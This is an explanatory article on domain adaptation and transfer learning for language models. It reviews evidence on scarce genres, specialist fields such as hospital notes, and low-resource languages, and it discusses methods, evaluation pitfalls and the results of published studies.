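# Do domain adaptation and transfer learning help language models on underrepresented genres, topics and languages?

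## What underrepresented text is and how models are adapted to it

Domain adaptation means altering a language model that learned mostly from one kind of text so that it works better on another. It is part of transfer learning, the wider set of techniques for applying what a model has learned from one body of data, task or language to another. Both fields exist because some kinds of text are much scarcer than others. Developers train language models largely on public web pages, which include plenty of English news, reviews and encyclopaedia articles, little text in Lao, and almost no hospital notes, since privacy rules keep those notes off the web.

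*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) measured how unevenly a web crawl covers languages. About 40% of the documents in the crawl were English. The rest fell into 1,868 language-script pairs, of which only 203 had at least 10,000 documents. People speak over 7,000 languages, so most are missing from the collection.

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports that accuracy rises with a language's resources in all six model families it covers. On questions where guessing would score 50%, Google's Gemma 4 reached 98.9% in the languages with the most resources, while all the models scored between 60% and 69% in those with the fewest. The gap is narrowing in some areas. In translation into and out of low-resource languages (those with little digital text), *M-GATE* (2026) puts the earliest models in its comparison at about 0.33 on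 a normalised scale and the best recent ones at about 0.74.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute probabilities for missing text from the text it is given. Pretraining sets those weights. The developer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), has the network predict them, and after each batch adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more probable. *A Survey on Transfer Learning in Natural Language Processing* (Alvafeai, AlShaibani and Ahmad, 2020) describes the two common forms of this training. In left-to-right modelling, the network predicts each token from the ones before it, so the probability of a passage is the product P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. In masked modelling, the developer blanks out random tokens and the network predicts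 them from the context on both sides. Chatbots are trained with left-to-right modelling, while many older adaptation experiments used BERT and RoBERTa, which are masked models.

Pretraining doesn't require labeled data, which is why the training text can run to trillions of tokens. But a kind of text that makes up a thousandth of the data contributes only about a thousandth of the adjustments to the model's weights.

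Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on labelled examples or instructions for a task. *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (Ramponi and Plank, 2020) describes the standard recipe in 2020 as keeping the pretrained weights, adding a new output layer for the task and training on a modest number of labelled examples. With chat models, developers more often fine-tune on written instructions paired with good answers. Both methods need someone to produce the labels or answers, and for clinical notes that person must be able to read the notes.

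Researchers evaluate the adapted model on a test set, a collection of examples with known answers held back from training. The simplest score is accuracy, the percentage of answers that are right. Accuracy is a poor guide when the task is to pick items out of a text, such as every drug name in a note, because a model that marks nothing is still right about most of the words. For such tasks, researchers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (P, the share of marked items that are correct) and recall (R, the share of true items that the model marked). The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), and scores are usually given on a scale from 0 to 100. If a model marks 80 drug names in notes that contain 100, and 60 of the 80 are correct, its precision is 75, its recall is 60 and its F1 is 66.7.

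In adaptation research, the source is the data a model has learned from, and the target is the different data on which it must perform. A model's out-of-distribution performance is its score on data that differs systematically from its training data. This score is normally lower than its score on unseen examples from the source.

### Genre, topic and language

A domain is a kind of text that may be defined by its genre, topic, medium or period. Genre is a text's purpose and style. A discharge note full of abbreviations and a textbook chapter can both describe pneumonia, but in very different sentences. Topic is subject matter. A newspaper's court report and its football report share a genre but need different vocabularies. Changing the language alters a text more drastically, because the same court report in Khmer has a different script, vocabulary and word order. Ramponi and Plank therefore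 treat transfer between languages as an extreme case of adaptation.

Formally, a domain is a pair {𝒳, P(X)}, where 𝒳 is the space of possible inputs and P(X) is a probability distribution over them. A task is a pair {𝒴, P(Y | X)}, where 𝒴 is the set of possible labels and P(Y | X) is the probability of each label given the text. Domain adaptation in the strict sense keeps the task fixed and deals with differences in the input distribution, P_source(X) ≠ P_target(X). Alvafeai and colleagues illustrate the possible changes with customer reviews. Moving from hotels to restaurants changes P(X), while moving from English to Arabic changes 𝒳 itself. If a review that counts as negative in one dataset would count as neutral in the other, P(Y | X) has changed. This is a harder problem because it cannot be detected from unlabelled target text alone.

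The boundaries between real domains are blurry, even though the notation is exact. For *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) hired 12 people to label about 9,100 English sentences with one of 11 genres and a library-catalogue topic. Three people labelled each sentence. Their agreement on genre, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.53 for single sentences and 0.66 for passages of five. Agreement on topic was about 0.52 with ten broad categories and around 0.4 with a hundred finer ones. All three readers of "Is that all that's left?" labelled it conversation, but it came from a work of fiction. So a label like "medical" is only a rough guide to what a dataset contains. One medical dataset may hold exam questions and another a nurse's shorthand, and a method that helps with the first may not help with the second.

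### How an average hides the long tail

*Adapting to the Long Tail* (Naik, Lehman and Rosé, 2021) uses "long tail" for the many genres, topics and languages that each have little training or test data. The tail is easy to neglect because the usual way of reporting results barely shows how models perform on it.

Suppose a test set is 95% news and 5% clinical notes, and a model scores 92% on the news and 50% on the notes. Its average is 0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 50 = 89.9%, which looks good. If a new method raises the score on notes to 60%, a large gain for anyone who works with them, the average rises by only half a point, to 90.4%. If the method also lowered the news score by a little over half a point, the average would not change.

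If the two genres are weighted equally, the score rises from 71% to 76% after the change, which makes the gain visible but also makes the score noisier. In a test set of 1,000 items, only 50 are notes, so the ten-point improvement on notes comes from just five more correct answers.

*HealMed* (HealMed Research Team, 2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-3-27B-it had nearly the same average scores, 65.0% and 65.3%, but the drop from the six higher-resource languages to the three lower-resource ones was 26.8 points for Qwen and 9.7 for Gemma. That works out to roughly 74% against 47% for Qwen, and 69% against 59% for Gemma. Losses also varied widely within the lower-resource group. Across the 14 models, the mean loss relative to English was 5.9 points in Thai, 15.4 in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu.

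Tests in small languages are also less reliable, because many are machine-translated from English. When medical experts corrected the translations for *HealMed*, measured accuracy in Zulu shifted by 5.8 points on average, sometimes up and sometimes down. A two-point difference on a machine-translated test in such a language is therefore weak evidence.

### Methods of adaptation and the data they need

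The available data largely determines which methods are possible. Supervised adaptation uses some labelled target examples, usually alongside many more labelled source examples. Unsupervised adaptation uses labelled source examples and only unlabelled target text. The name is a little misleading, since the source labels do supervise the training. Ramponi and Plank consider the unsupervised setting more realistic, because raw text is often plentiful where labels are missing.

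Four older families of methods are used mainly in the unsupervised setting, and all of them use labelled source examples and unlabelled target text. Feature alignment relies on signals that work the same way in both domains. In product reviews, "excellent" is praise for a book or a blender, so words that tend to appear near it, perhaps "gripping" for the book and "sturdy" for the blender, can come to share a representation. Adversarial adaptation has a similar aim, and trains the model until a classifier cannot tell source text from target text using the model's internal representations.

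In self-training, also called pseudo-labelling, a model trained on the source predicts labels for target text, and the developer then trains on the confident predictions as if they were human labels. Instance weighting gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target, so it needs only enough target text to judge the resemblance.

Continued pretraining, also called domain-adaptive or continual pretraining, trains a pretrained model further on target text with the original objective. The text needs no labels, but there must be a lot of it. For German medicine, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, filtered 7.3 million documents out of the German part of FineWeb2. Most languages in FineWeb2 have fewer than 10,000 documents on all subjects combined. Hospitals may hold millions of notes that they are not free to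 share. Continued pretraining can therefore be out of reach where text is scarcest, even though it requires no labelling.

Fine-tuning on the target is supervised, so it needs labelled target examples or target-specific instructions. It needs far fewer of these than continued pretraining needs documents, and developers often do it as a second stage after continued pretraining.

Adapters and low-rank updates train far fewer weights than full training does, using the same data. An adapter is a small module added to the network and trained while the original weights stay frozen. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also freezes the original weights, but it adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, or 256 times fewer. *Transformer-Based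 Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) reports that these methods typically reduce the number of trainable weights by two to three orders of magnitude, with a small loss of quality.

Model merging combines the weights of two models, usually an adapted model and the base model it came from. The simplest version takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights. *Effect of Model Merging in Domain-Specific Ad-hoc Retrieval* (2025) uses it to combine a search model with a model that has domain knowledge, without further fine-tuning. Merging needs no training data, but the two models must be compatible. Doll and colleagues use a curved variant of the average to recover the ability to follow instructions, which their models had partly lost during continued pretraining.

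That loss is an example of forgetting, in which further training weakens a model's earlier abilities. Another remedy is replay, which mixes general or earlier data into the adaptation text. Adaptation can also make target performance worse because of the method or the source data, which researchers call negative transfer.

### Three meanings of "improves"

A claim that adaptation improves a model can mean that the adapted model beats its base model, a larger general model, or the same base model with relevant text in the prompt. Comparing it with the base model isolates the effect of adaptation, provided that everything else, including the test and the prompt, stays the same. The other two comparisons show whether adaptation is worth doing, because a user could choose a larger model or add relevant text to the prompt instead.

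*DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 12 Southeast Asian languages, eight of them low-resource. One model was SEA-LION v4, which the national programme AI Singapore made by adapting Gemma 3 27B to the region, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. On school mathematics in the low-resource languages, SEA-LION scored 83.8%, Gemma 83.6% and the general commercial model Gemini-3.7-Flash 96.4%. That part of the test had 2,000 questions, so SEA-LION answered about four more correctly than Gemma. It was half a point ahead of Gemma in question answering and 0.9 points behind in summarisation. *DeepSEA* nonetheless calls regional pretraining "a vital strategy", which is hard to reconcile with SEA-LION's near tie with its base model.

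Gemma 3 27B was already fairly strong in these languages, and adaptation has more room to improve a weaker base model. The small general model Qwen2.5-7B scored 93.2% on mathematics problems in English but 36.2% on the same problems in the low-resource languages. The gap evidently reflects weakness in those languages rather than in arithmetic.

It is hard for an adapted model to match a larger general one. In German medicine, continued pretraining and merging raised the score of a model with 7 billion parameters (weights) from 59.1% to 65.3%, but an unadapted model with 24 billion scored 71.9%. In the three lower-resource languages of *HealMed*, the five commercial general models averaged between 79% and 84%, and no open or medically specialised model exceeded 60%. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) found that both commercial systems in their dialogue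 games outperformed every open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) in all 24 official EU languages. They infer that parity between languages is achievable, but not from public web crawls alone. A hospital that has to keep patient data on its own modest hardware may not be able to use the stronger commercial model, and in that case what matters is the gain over the base model.

Studies of adaptation can easily leave out the alternative of supplying domain text in the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt with the question, leaving the model's weights unchanged. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) tested the two approaches separately and together on 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.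 The general model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, scored 46.4% without retrieved passages and 47.3% with them. MedGemma, a version of the model adapted to medicine, scored 53.3% without passages and 51.4% with them. Adaptation alone gained 6.8 points over the general model without passages and 6.0 points over the general model with them, while adding passages made no statistically significant difference to either model.

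Adaptation clearly did better on this exam, with this library. The passages were explanations written for a different medical exam, and the questions mostly require reasoning about a patient's case, which looking up a fact may not shorten. Buskila also notes that a model this small may struggle to use three extra passages at all, and that earlier work showed retrieval helping larger models more.

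## A review of 100 transfer-learning papers

Buskila's experiment covers only one subject and one pair of models. Naik and colleagues reviewed 100 papers to find out whether transfer-learning research had fixed the poor performance of language models on the long tail. For each paper, they recorded the tasks, the source and target text, the underlying model, the adaptation method, the rival methods, the data setting and the results. The final version of their review came out in 2022, but the newest papers in it date from December 2020, so it covers models of BERT's generation and earlier but not chat models.

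### Choosing the papers

The review began with 25,141 abstracts from nine leading computational linguistics venues, taken from a database of academic papers. Of these, 382 contained the phrase "domain adaptation" or "transfer learning" in the title or abstract. The researchers screened the 382 by hand and removed work on generating text, such as machine translation, which left 266. The review covers all 23 of these with at least 100 citations, plus 77 drawn at random from the others that had been cited at least once.

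Naik and colleagues searched by keyword, which misses papers that use other words. They found 232 more papers on transfer learning by following citations and looking for similar abstracts. When they plotted all the abstracts by similarity, the missed papers were spread over the same areas as those from the keyword search, so they concluded that a fuller sample would probably have given similar results. They add that such plots are not always reliable.

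The review's sample is adequate for showing which genres and languages researchers study. It is less suitable for judging pretraining, because it lacks the papers that introduced the best-known pretrained models. The review missed the papers on BERT, ELMo and BART, and those on RoBERTa and T5 appeared outside the nine venues it covered.

### What the papers tested

Ten of the 100 papers were surveys, position papers or comparisons of existing methods, so the counts here cover the other 90. Text classification was by far the most common task. Sentiment was the most common kind of classification, largely because of one convenient dataset of Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. Fewer than a tenth of the studies dealt with tasks whose output has a complex structure, such as working out the grammar of a sentence or which phrases refer to the same person. Most of the studies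 tested only on English.

Few papers used specialist text. Ten used clinical text and nine used biomedical text, but only three each used scientific, financial or literary text, and one used defence and security reports. Three papers are too few to show what works in finance. Text that isn't continuous narrative was slightly more common, with 12 papers on Twitter, 10 on conversations, eight on forums and six on emails. A paper could count in several of these groups, so adding the counts would overstate the number of separate papers.

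Most studies also assumed labelled data from both the source and the target, but long-tail domains often lack labelled data. Naik and colleagues call for more tests with no target labels, with several small sources instead of one large one, and with target text that arrives a piece at a time. They also want tests of "source-free" adaptation, where the developer has a trained model but not the data it was trained on. This could happen when a hospital receives a model from another hospital but isn't allowed to see that hospital's notes.

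### Strong results and mixed results

Naik and colleagues counted how often each method did well on each kind of text, wherever there were enough studies of the combination. They called a result strong if the method beat all others in every setting the paper tested, and mixed if it lost in some. They excluded papers that used the method only as a baseline, an existing method that a new one is compared against.

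In the review's categories, feature augmentation covers feature alignment and related methods. Loss augmentation adds a second term to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. This term may come from an adversarial classifier or from another task that the model learns at the same time (multi-task training).

| Method | Tested on | Strong | Mixed | Baseline only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
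| Feature augmentation | Text classification | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Feature augmentation | Finding names and similar items | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Feature augmentation | Specialist domains | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Loss augmentation | Text classification | 11 | 2 | 8 |
| Loss augmentation | Non-narrative text | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Pretraining | Text classification | 8 | 1 | 4 |

Naik and colleagues conclude that feature augmentation is weaker than its popularity suggests and that the other two are "extremely promising". The counts give some support for this, but they are not a reliable basis for choosing a method.

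One problem is that a paper is less likely to get a strong result if it tests more domain pairs. Suppose a method has a 90% chance of winning on any one pair, independently of the rest. It would win on all of four pairs 66% of the time, but on all twelve source-target pairs of the four Amazon categories only 28% of the time. A paper that tested all twelve would probably end up in the mixed column even if its method were equally good.

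Excluding papers that use a method only as a baseline has the opposite effect, because it removes many cases where the method was outperformed. People usually publish a new method because it beat the baselines. If every baseline-only paper on text classification counted as such a case, feature augmentation would have strong results in 6 of 25 papers, loss augmentation in 11 of 21 and pretraining in 8 of 13. The order would stay the same, but the share of loss augmentation papers with strong results would fall from 85% to about half.

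The counts are also small. Fisher's exact test, which suits such counts, gives a p-value of about 0.10 for the difference between 11 to 2 and 6 to 7. If the two methods were equally likely to produce strong results, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten.

The counts also don't measure the size of any gain. A method is rated strong if it beats its rivals by 0.2 points everywhere, but mixed if it gains ten points on three domains and narrowly loses on a fourth. The mixed method may be the better choice for someone with a large set of hospital notes.

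Publication adds a further bias. Negative results were rare in the sample, and many authors did not examine the domain pairs on which their method had failed. If 40 teams each tried a worthless method on two pairs, about ten would see gains on both by chance, and if only those ten published, the literature would show ten successes and no failures. The sampling may have made this worse because it included every highly cited paper and excluded all uncited ones.

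Finally, researchers tested different methods on different text. Social media has plenty of unlabelled posts, with likes and shares that can serve as rough labels, which suits pretraining and multi-task training. Specialist fields seldom have similar data, so researchers there more often used feature augmentation, and its weaker record may partly reflect harder text. Naik and colleagues' evidence map lists nine papers that tried loss augmentation on specialist text and five that tried pretraining, too few for the review to score either method. A fair comparison would test all the methods on the same text. When Naik and colleagues did this with hospital notes, pretraining did not come first in any setting.

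### Distance between domains, and their several dimensions

Ten papers in the sample tested on both specialist and non-narrative text. In five of them, Naik and colleagues found two ideas that seemed to help but that later pretraining work had mostly ignored.

The first is to measure the distance between source and target and use it in adaptation. One of the five papers, from 2010, used similarity to choose a mixture of models trained on different domains, and improved results on biomedical, literary and conversational text. Another, from 2018, added two penalties on distance during training and reported gains on medical text and Twitter. A distance measure might also help predict how well a method will work on a new target.

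The results in *Adaptive Multi-Task Transfer Learning for Chinese Word Segmentation in Medical Text* (Xing and colleagues, 2018) are more revealing because they are uneven. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so software often has to decide first where each word ends, and medical vocabulary makes that difficult. Xing and colleagues trained on all of a source collection and a tenth of the labelled target data, with a penalty on the distance between the model's internal representations of the two. Naik and colleagues report that the method improved results on 4 of 6 transfers between medical collections and 5 of 9 from general to medical text. In the original paper's scores, however, it beats every rival method on 4 of those 9.

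All 15 transfers beat training on the small target set alone. The losses were to ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model on the source and then on the target. When the source was hospital records from respiratory medicine and the target was records from cardiology, fine-tuning reached an F1 of 90.6 and the best version of the distance method reached 87.7. The distance method did better when the source was general text unlike hospital records. So it seems to help with distant pairs and hurt with close ones. A count of wins hides this pattern, as does the abstract, where Xing and colleagues claim "consistently higher accuracy" than other transfer methods.

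The second idea is that domains differ in several ways. A doctor's tweet about a drug shares its topic with a clinical note and its medium with a football fan's tweet, and a model could learn from both. Most methods distinguish only "source" from "target", but the review includes exceptions. Yang and Eisenstein (2015) gave each attribute of a domain its own vector, a list of numbers that the model can use, and reported gains on 4 of 5 kinds of web text and 10 of 11 literary periods. Arnold and colleagues (2008) arranged features in a hierarchy so that a model could fall back on general ones when specific ones failed, and improved the recognition of names in email.

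Five papers share an idea and mostly succeeded, but showing that the idea caused the success requires running the same method with and without it. Xing and colleagues did this and found that the distance penalty improved results by about one point on average. The gain is real but small, and their model was a recurrent network, an older design without BERT-style pretraining.

### Combining methods

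Domains differ in several ways, so it seems sensible to combine methods that address different kinds of difference. In the sample, 23 studies did this, seven of them on long-tail text. Several reported improvements, but Naik and colleagues found that none had analysed when a combination works. The only systematic study they could cite was ten years older than the newest papers they reviewed.

*The Necessity of Combining Adaptation Methods* (Chang, Connor and Roth, 2010) argues that adaptation has two parts, which correspond to P(X) and P(Y | X) in the formal definition. Unlabelled text can help with a shift in P(X), because it shows which words behave alike in the two domains. A shift in P(Y | X), where the same text should get a different label, requires labelled target examples.

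For the second part, they analysed a popular method called "frustratingly easy" adaptation. It makes copies of every feature, one shared between the domains and one for each domain. The word "bank" in a source-domain text, for example, activates the shared copy and the source copy, so the classifier can learn both what the word usually indicates and what it indicates in the source domain.

Chang and colleagues worked out when this should pay. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the ideal classifiers for the two domains, so that c = 1 when they are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. For a simple classifier, the upper bound on the number of mistakes over both domains is proportional to:

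- 2 with a separate model for each domain
- 4(2 − c)/3 with copied features
- 1 with all the data pooled, if the two tasks are identical

Copying features has a lower bound than separate models when 4(2 − c)/3 < 2, or c > 1/2. But at c = 1 its bound is 4/3, and pooling the data is better. The method therefore suits domains that are similar but not too similar. In simulations with 100 source examples and 40 target examples, it began to do better than training on the target alone at a cosine of about 0.6, close to the predicted 1/2, and pooling did better than copying features as the cosine neared 1.

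They then tried real text, using one collection of labelled names as the source and another, MUC-7, as the target. To make the domains more similar, they added lists of names and clusters of words that occur in similar contexts, which they computed from unlabelled news. The scores are F1, and the small target set is about a fifth the size of the large one.

| Labelled target data | Clusters and name lists | Target only | Copied features | Copied, shared copy weighted up | Pooled |
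|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No | 58.6 | 70.5 | 74.3 | 73.1 |
| Small | Yes | 77.5 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Large | No | 73.0 | 78.2 | 80.1 | 78.7 |
| Large | Yes | 85.4 | 86.4 | 86.2 | 86.5 |

With the small set, the clusters and lists alone added 18.9 points and pooling in the source labels alone added 14.5. Together they added 24.7, well short of the sum. With the large set and the clusters in place, the source labels added only 1.1 points. The weighted version of copied features was the best way to use the source labels in both cases without the clusters, but plain pooling did as well or slightly better with them. A second task, deciding which sense a preposition has, showed a similar pattern with smaller gains.

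These were linear classifiers with hand-designed features, and a pretrained model would now replace the word clusters. If the analogy holds, pretraining should leave less for other adaptation methods to add. Wright and Augenstein (2020) found roughly that in *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on three of the Amazon categories and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each category. Plain DistilBERT averaged 89.5% over five runs. With adversarial training it scored 89.3% or 89.6%, depending on the layer where they applied it. On a harder task, spotting rumours in tweets about news events, adversarial training lowered F1 from 62.3 to 61.4 or 61.7.

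Wright and Augenstein got a small improvement by training a separate model on each source domain and averaging these models' predictions with those of a shared model, which gave up to 90.0% on the reviews and 64.1 on the rumours. More elaborate ways of weighting the models generally did no better than averaging, probably because the separate DistilBERT models agreed with one another much more than older networks did, so changing their weights had little effect.

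Loss augmentation has a record of 11 to 2 on the scorecard, but it includes adversarial training, which here added nothing useful to a pretrained model on the field's most popular dataset. The category also includes multi-task training, and the counts do not show which of the two methods produced the wins.

The other failure in the review is an example of how such results go underreported. Jochim and Schütze (2014), in *Improving Citation Polarity Classification with Product Reviews*, used Amazon reviews to help a classifier tell approving citations in scientific papers from critical ones. Training on electronics reviews, with a method that learns shared features from unlabelled text, raised F1 to 59.2, from 51.9 with citation data alone. They also combined that method with several that use target labels. The combinations tended to beat the label-based methods but never beat the shared-feature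 method's best score on its own. The paper gives this result one short paragraph and no figures, "due to space constraints". The figures might not have settled much, since there were only 358 labelled citation sentences, but without them a reader can't see which methods combine badly.

### Ontologies and other outside knowledge

Some specialist fields have little text to share but have spent decades organising their knowledge. Medicine, for example, has the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of terms and the relations between them. It records that pneumonia is a lung disease, for instance. An ontology like this seems like an ideal substitute for missing data.

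Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, tested whether the ontology helps on a task where a model reads two sentences about a patient and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Without outside knowledge, their three neural models scored between 70.2% and 73.5%. They first used the ontology to move the models' word vectors for directly related terms closer together, which lowered accuracy by 1.7, 2.0 and 2.7 points. They suggest this technique suits synonyms better than the ontology's more varied relations. Few of the sentence pairs contained directly linked concepts anyway.

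Their second technique let a model attend more to pairs of words whose concepts are close in the ontology, even if several steps apart. It improved the two models they tried it with by 0 to 0.3 points, averaged over six runs. Gains of that size would make little difference to a user.

Plain text helped more. Romanov and Shivade trained word vectors on about two million hospital notes, which improved the three models by 1.1, 2.3 and 1.2 points. Vectors trained on biomedical abstracts improved them by only 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 points, despite using almost three times as much text. Both collections are medical, but only the notes are in the same genre as the test data.

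In one of the review's more encouraging cases, a team adapted hand-written rules for finding names and matched the scores of trained models. In another, a team used its understanding of the task to design a useful side exercise, predicting hashtags, for a model that detects people's stance on an issue. Both approaches depend on an expert's time. No team in the sample had tried giving the model a written description of the task. Naik and colleagues mention such descriptions as a newly popular source of knowledge, and most people now use language models this way.

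### Coverage since 2020

Later reviews cover more fields. Rostam and Kertész (2025), in *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification*, reviewed 41 articles from 2018 to January 2024, in fields including radiology, nuclear engineering, materials science and humanitarian work as well as biomedicine and finance. *Domain adaptation of large language models for geotechnical applications* (2026) reviews work in soil and rock engineering. It reports substantial improvements from adaptation but lists scarce data and difficulties with validation among the limits.

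Languages also get more attention. *Advancing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Hossain, Banik and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic review devoted to them. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data*, Szep, Rueckert and colleagues (2026) treat specialist domains and low-resource languages as two cases of the same shortage of data. They advise that the relevance of text often matters more than its quantity, which agrees with the result for hospital notes. They also describe adversarial training as prone to instability, a less favourable judgement than the 2022 scorecard suggests.

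It is harder to say whether the balance of research has shifted. Naik and colleagues drew most of their sample at random from work on transfer learning, so their counts give some indication of what researchers chose to study. The later reviews were limited to specialist fields or small languages, so they can't show whether such work has become more common. The old bias has not gone away either. Rostam and Kertész express "high certainty" that pretrained models are effective for domain-specific classification, but they acknowledge a risk of publication bias in the same assessment of their evidence.

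## Adapting without target labels: hospital notes and product reviews

After their review, Naik and colleagues ran an experiment that used no target labels. They trained models on labelled news, tested them on hospital notes, and compared continued pretraining with adversarial adaptation, self-training and instance weighting.

### How the methods work

Adversarial adaptation divides a model into an encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers (its representation), and a task classifier, which predicts the label from those numbers. The developer adds a domain classifier, which uses the same numbers to predict whether the text came from the source or the target. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, give the loss for the encoder and task classifier as:

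L = L_task − w · L_domain

L_task is the error on labelled source examples, L_domain is the domain classifier's error, and w is a weight that the developer chooses. Training adjusts the domain classifier to lower L_domain. It also adjusts the encoder to lower L, which means reducing task errors while increasing the domain classifier's errors. If this works, the domain classifier does no better than chance, and a task classifier trained on source representations should also work on target ones. If w is too large, the encoder can discard information that the task needs. For example, an encoder that gave every text the same representation would reduce the domain classifier to chance, but it would be useless for the task.

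Correlation alignment serves the same purpose but uses no domain classifier. It penalises differences between the source and target representations in their averages and covariances (how the numbers vary together).

In self-training, the developer sets a confidence threshold, such as 85%, and keeps only the model's predictions above it. A new model then trains on these together with the source data, and the cycle can repeat. This helps if the confident predictions are mostly right, since the new model learns any wrong ones as if they were correct.

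In instance weighting, a classifier learns to tell source from target text, then scores every source example by how likely it is to be target text. If it gives a news story about a hospital a 30% probability of being a hospital note and a football report 1%, the hospital story counts 30 times as much as the football report when the task model is trained.

Weighting is justified because, if P(Y | X) is the same in both domains, the average loss on the target equals the average of loss × P_target(x) / P_source(x) on the source. Naik and colleagues used the classifier's probability as the weight, which is a rough substitute for this ratio. Weighting cannot help with text that the source lacks altogether, such as "pt c/o SOB" (patient complains of shortness of breath) if no news story contains it.

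### A bound on the target error

The usual theoretical argument for matching representations comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a classifier h that chooses between two labels, they prove that:

ε_target(h) ≤ ε_source(h) + ½ d(source, target) + λ

The ε terms are error rates. Half of d is the largest possible difference between how often two classifiers of the kind under study disagree with each other on source text and how often they disagree on target text. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier of that kind can achieve. If the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 10% and λ is 4%, the target error is at most 19%. When developers estimate d from samples, the bound has a further term that shrinks as they collect more unlabelled text.

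Estimating d requires no labels. Ben-David and colleagues show that a closely related divergence can be computed from the error of a domain classifier, with lower error meaning larger divergence. Adversarial adaptation builds on this by training the encoder to make the domains hard to separate while keeping the source error low. This reduces the first two terms of the bound but leaves out λ, which requires target labels to compute.

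Changing the representation can make λ much larger. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with numbers instead of text. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ have label 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ have label 1. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" correctly labels every input in both domains, so λ is 0.

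Suppose the encoder adds 1 to each source number and subtracts 1 from each target number. Both domains then fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so no domain classifier could tell them apart. But label 1 now belongs to source numbers above ½ and to target numbers below ½. Any classifier that is right about a number in one domain is therefore wrong about it in the other. Its two error rates add up to 100%, and if it is perfect on the source, it gets every target input wrong. Something similar would happen in text if an encoder gave "positive" the same representation in "a positive review" and "a positive biopsy".

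Matching also causes errors when the labels occur in different proportions in the source and target. Suppose half of the source reviews are negative but only a fifth of the target reviews are. If the two sets of representations have the same distribution, the classifier must call the same share of reviews negative in both. A classifier that is perfect on the source will therefore call half of the target reviews negative and misclassify at least 30% of the target reviews. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this, and *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls such methods "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ.

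In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on images of digits, target accuracy rose during the first few iterations of adversarial training and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. A developer without target labels could measure only source accuracy and would miss the decline. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) likewise warns that matching representations across domains can add unobservable error.

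### From news to hospital notes

Naik and colleagues used BERT with an added layer that labels each word. In one task, the model learned to mark events in news articles and was then tested on discharge summaries from i2b2 2012, part of a series of clinical research datasets, and on medical records from the MTSamples collection.

The other task was to mark entities. The news data labelled people, organisations, locations and miscellaneous names. Two of the clinical datasets, i2b2 2006 and 2014, label private details such as names, hospitals, dates and phone numbers, which partly correspond to the news labels. The third, i2b2 2010, labels medical problems, tests and treatments, which do not correspond to them. The researchers therefore calculated two F1 scores, one that required the right entity type and one that ignored type. For i2b2 2010 they used only the score that ignored type.

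| Task and target | Unadapted | Adversarial | Self-training | Instance weighting | Continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events, i2b2 2012 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 18.2 | 26.6 | 16.6 |
| Events, MTSamples | 63.0 | 70.3 | 55.1 | 63.1 | 61.2 |
| Entities without types, i2b2 2006 | 20.1 | 18.3 | 22.6 | 20.2 | 20.7 |
| Entities without types, i2b2 2010 | 15.7 | 21.7 | 8.3 | 17.9 | 19.1 |
| Entities without types, i2b2 2014 | 25.7 | 28.0 | 31.5 | 24.4 | 27.3 |
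| Entities with types, i2b2 2006 | 13.3 | 16.0 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 11.1 |
| Entities with types, i2b2 2014 | 25.9 | 24.2 | 27.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |

Adversarial adaptation scored highest in four rows and self-training in the other three. On average across all seven, adversarial adaptation gained 2.8 points over the unadapted model and instance weighting gained 0.4, while self-training lost 1.4 and continued pretraining lost 1.7. Naik and colleagues suggest that continued pretraining made the model forget some of what it knew. They report one score per combination and no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

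Self-training was the riskiest choice. It gained 5.8 points on i2b2 2014 without types but lost 7.4 on i2b2 2010 and 7.9 on MTSamples. Naik and colleagues suggest that errors by the news-trained model partly explain the loss on i2b2 2010. A model trained to find names is unlikely to mark "chest pain" as an entity, and it may make this error with high confidence.

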